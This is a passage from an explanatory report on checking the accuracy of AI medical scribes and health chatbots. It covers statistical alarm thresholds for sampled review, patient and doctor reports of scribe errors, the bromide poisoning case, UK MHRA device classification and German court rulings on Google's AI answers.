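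Testing a new version on the same documents as the old one can reveal a change in performance even when there are few failures. Suppose the new version fails on nine documents that the old one handled correctly, and succeeds on one where the old one failed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. But the hospital has to know when to retest, and none of the three commercial scribes in the audit by Fox and colleagues showed a version number. If the hospital ran a small fixed test every week, it would not have to rely on the supplier to announce updates.

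Duke University's health system has published more about how people use its tool than about how often the tool makes errors. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, analysed 80,465 tasks that 2,635 people gave to Scout, which answers questions about a patient's record and links each claim to its source. They tracked use, response times and costs over 11 months but did not study accuracy.

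The evidence on accuracy comes from a randomised trial in late 2025, in which Scout cut the time per task by 38% and did no worse on accuracy or completeness. Reviewers checked 187 of its claims and found no fabrications. With a sample of that size, the true fabrication rate could still be as high as 1.6% (the approximate 95% upper bound, calculated as 3/*n*).

Duke has changed the tool since the trial. In May 2026, 31.7% of tasks searched a patient's entire record, but by July Duke had replaced that option with a two-year window. Searching less text is much cheaper, but the answer could now omit a relevant operation from 2019. The trial could not have measured the effect of this limit.

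### When should an alarm sound?

Suppose a hospital reviews 200 randomly chosen summaries a week from a tool that fails on 1% of them. It expects two failures a week, but chance will sometimes produce four or five, so it sets the alarm at six. If *p* is the true failure rate, the chance of an alarm in any week is

1 − Σₖ₌₀⁵ C(200, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* summaries out of 200.

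| True failure rate | Chance of an alarm each week | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no change) | 1.6% | 62 weeks |
| 2% | 21% | 5 weeks |
| 3% | 56% | 2 weeks |
| 5% | 94% | 1 week |

The alarm is good at detecting a collapse in quality but misses a doubling of the failure rate in almost 80% of weeks. Setting the threshold at five failures would catch a doubling in 37% of weeks but raise the false alarm rate to 5%.

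Combining several weeks of results works better. Over four weeks, the weekly alarm has about a 6% chance of giving at least one false alarm and a 62% chance of detecting a doubling of the failure rate. A single alarm triggered by 13 failures among the four weeks' 800 summaries has the same chance of a false alarm but detects a doubling 81% of the time. To do as well within one week, the hospital would have to review about 1,200 summaries, which would take 200 hours at ten minutes each.

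Severe errors are harder to monitor because they are rarer. If one summary in 1,000 contains a severe error, reviewers will find one every five weeks on average, and they could take many months to notice that the rate had doubled.

### What users report

Users can report problems with any summary, including those that reviewers never sample. Doctors' feedback was an important part of a ten-week Stanford pilot of MedAgentBrief, which drafts discharge summaries. According to epocrates, the tool drafted and refined each summary, checked it for hallucinations and linked every statement to a note in the record. The 11 senior doctors on the ward received the drafts by email and could use, edit or ignore them.

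Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* reports that doctors' feedback mentioned some omissions and inaccuracies but few hallucinations, and that the summaries generally got low risk ratings. The feedback covers only the errors the doctors noticed. According to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), the doctors felt much less burnt out, although they saved little time.

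Doctors elsewhere have reported more serious problems. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* reports an August 2025 survey of 1,003 British GPs. Of the 141 who used a scribe, 32% said errors occurred often or always, including 14% who reported errors with significant to critical implications. Even so, 55% rated the scribe's notes as better than standard ones. In Australia, AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are 'frequent'* describes reports that the medical insurer Avant collected from doctors. One scribe recorded a neurological examination that never took place, and another recorded a prescription for an oral contraceptive as being for a man.

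Patients can notice errors that their doctors miss, because they know what they said and what has happened to them. Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, published *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* on 16 July 2026. It draws on a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults and 44 stories that people volunteered.

Several of these people had found errors that a clinician had missed. One summary contained a wrong diagnosis, which the patient recognised because they worked in healthcare. The service eventually corrected it but told the patient it was a typo. Another patient, who has a communication disability, read notes in the NHS app that did not match what they had meant to say.

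Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, gives further cases from the warning:

- A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage, but the scribe dropped "null" and the patient heard that they had the condition.
- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name.
- A summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.
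- A note recorded that the doctor had told the patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

These cases don't show how common such errors are, and Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians. One person wrote that a clinic letter was more accurate than some earlier ones. Patients can't be expected to catch most errors. Of the 2,795 people in the poll who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% didn't know of a scribe being used. Many of their clinicians may not have used one, but patients who don't know about a scribe have less reason to check the note. Healthwatch wants services to tell patients about scribes when they book, and regulators to set out how staff must check summaries and where patients can complain.

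### Harm that leaves no record

Answers from chatbots and search engines often leave nothing for a doctor or regulator to examine, whereas a faulty clinical note stays in the patient's record, where someone may find it. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan et al., 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride out of his diet. He replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which poisoned him, and he went to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned about ChatGPT only after days of treatment and could never retrieve the conversation, so they couldn't establish what it had advised.

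DeVerna and colleagues argue that this problem is systematic. Reports of harm from a drug go to a public system, where they accumulate until a pattern appears. No such system exists for harmful AI health answers, and only the company can see the conversations. Many people also never connect the harm with the answer. For example, someone whom a chatbot wrongly reassured may not realise that this delayed their diagnosis.

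Users can sometimes keep evidence of an error, such as the screenshot of the false "Netanyahu arrested" notification, but they rarely save an answer that looks right. DeVerna and colleagues therefore want users to have a right to their own health conversations, companies to report harmful answers, and independent researchers to have access to the live systems. They acknowledge that companies have an incentive to under-report, that wider access puts private health data at risk, and that large platforms already fall well short of similar access rules in the European Union. Their paper is an argument without new data, so it doesn't measure how much harm goes unrecorded.

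Incident databases collect some of the missing cases, mostly from press reports. The OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026) records an outside audit by the auditor general of Ontario, Canada. Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that scribes recommended by the provincial government regularly produced wrong, incomplete or invented information. The auditors reviewed tests on two simulated consultations.

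A government official disputed how serious the errors were, but the OECD's monitor still classes the case as an incident on the ground that harm has occurred at least indirectly. The monitor's explanation, which is labelled "AI generated", also cites evidence that doctors use the scribes. But a test with simulated patients can't show that a real patient was harmed, so the number of incidents in such a database doesn't measure how many people were injured. The audit was still useful because, unlike user reports, it tested the tools without waiting for someone to complain.

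### Are AI scribes medical devices?

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) does not treat an ordinary AI scribe as a medical device. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (29 July 2026) bases a product's classification on the maker's intended purpose, including the claims in its advertising. The table summarises six of the document's nine examples.

| What the product does | Medical device? |
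|---|---|
| Summarises a consultation for the clinician to review | No |
| Drafts a discharge summary or letter for review | No |
| Suggests clinical codes for conditions named in the conversation | No |
| Summarises a consultation, and the maker claims that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| Adds "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Saves notes without review and orders tests itself | Yes |

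The first and fourth products differ only in their marketing. The guidance also states that unintended outputs do not in themselves give a product a new purpose. A scribe therefore does not become a medical device by occasionally inventing a diagnosis, although the MHRA expects makers to reduce that risk through design before relying on warnings.

Makers of scribes classed as medical devices must register with the MHRA, monitor their products after release and report serious incidents through its Yellow Card scheme, according to *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, by the law firm Bird & Bird. For other scribes, much of the responsibility falls on the NHS. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, states that users remain responsible for checking and approving what a scribe writes. It also says hospital boards should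 have clear incident reporting, continuous monitoring, and contracts that let them audit the product, including when the supplier updates the model.

The case for the MHRA's position is that a summary records what the doctor and patient said, and the doctor still makes the decisions. If every program that handles medical text were regulated as a medical device, the rules would also cover software that merely displays a reference book. But the Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that the guidance leaves responsibility with individual clinicians and hospitals, and that similar products could face different rules because they are marketed differently. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that critics also object to relying on doctors with no training in assessing such products.

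The critics have the stronger case on safety, because the MHRA's distinction depends on a review that often fails to catch errors. A note that omits an allergy can change a patient's treatment no matter how the maker describes the product. Classing the product as a device would require the maker to look for such errors after release, though it would not prevent them. The position may change, as MedDeviceGuide reports that England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, is examining hospital scribes and should report in summer 2027.

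### Whose statement is an AI answer?

German courts have started to rule on whether Google is responsible for statements about people and companies in its AI answers. Search Engine Journal describes three rulings from 2026.

In May, the Regional Court of Munich considered AI Overviews that linked two publishers to fraud and subscription traps. None of the cited sources made those claims. Google argued that users could check the sources themselves. The court replied that an overview reads as a complete statement, and that Google's system had combined material from other sites into new statements of its own. It held Google directly liable and ordered it to stop repeating the claims.

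In early June, a Berlin court took a different view in a trademark case. A perfume company had complained that AI Overviews named its brands next to links to cheaper imitations. The court treated the overview as a new format of search result that bundles information from other sites, and found no infringement.

On 24 September, the Regional Court of Aachen followed the Munich court. A local doctor had left his post as a chief physician and professor in June. When people asked Google's AI Mode why, it answered with a serious criminal allegation and described court proceedings that were real but involved another former professor. The doctor told Google about the error in August, and in September the company told him it would take no action. The court then ordered Google to stop spreading three versions of the answer, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. It acted urgently, without first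 hearing from Google.

The rulings conflict less than their descriptions of the product suggest. In Berlin, the overview accurately repeated what other sites had published, while in Munich and Aachen the answers contained connections that were not in any source. A court could hold Google liable for false claims its system creates and still protect the company when the system summarises a page faithfully.

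Google's argument that users can check the sources is weak in practice. Search Engine Journal cites Pew research in which users clicked a link inside the AI summary on only 1% of searches that showed a summary. The Aachen court suggested that Google could compare its answers with the source sites. Google has a better argument here, because checking every answer would take computing power and time. The news-checking system described earlier needed about a minute per summary. Google might instead stop answering questions about private individuals, which would protect them but also remove accurate answers.

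No higher court has resolved the question. Google announced an appeal against the Munich ruling but then settled the case, according to The Decoder, as cited by Search Engine Journal. Google can still challenge the Aachen order.

The Munich and Aachen rulings protect people and companies that an answer describes falsely, but not readers who follow bad advice. DeVerna and colleagues think the Munich reasoning could apply to health answers too, although they note that the ruling was preliminary and concerned reputation. They want American lawmakers to extend doctors' malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance. They also want lawmakers to remove any immunity for harmful health answers under Section 230, the law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. An injured user would still have to prove what the chatbot answered, which the doctors in the bromide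 case could not do.
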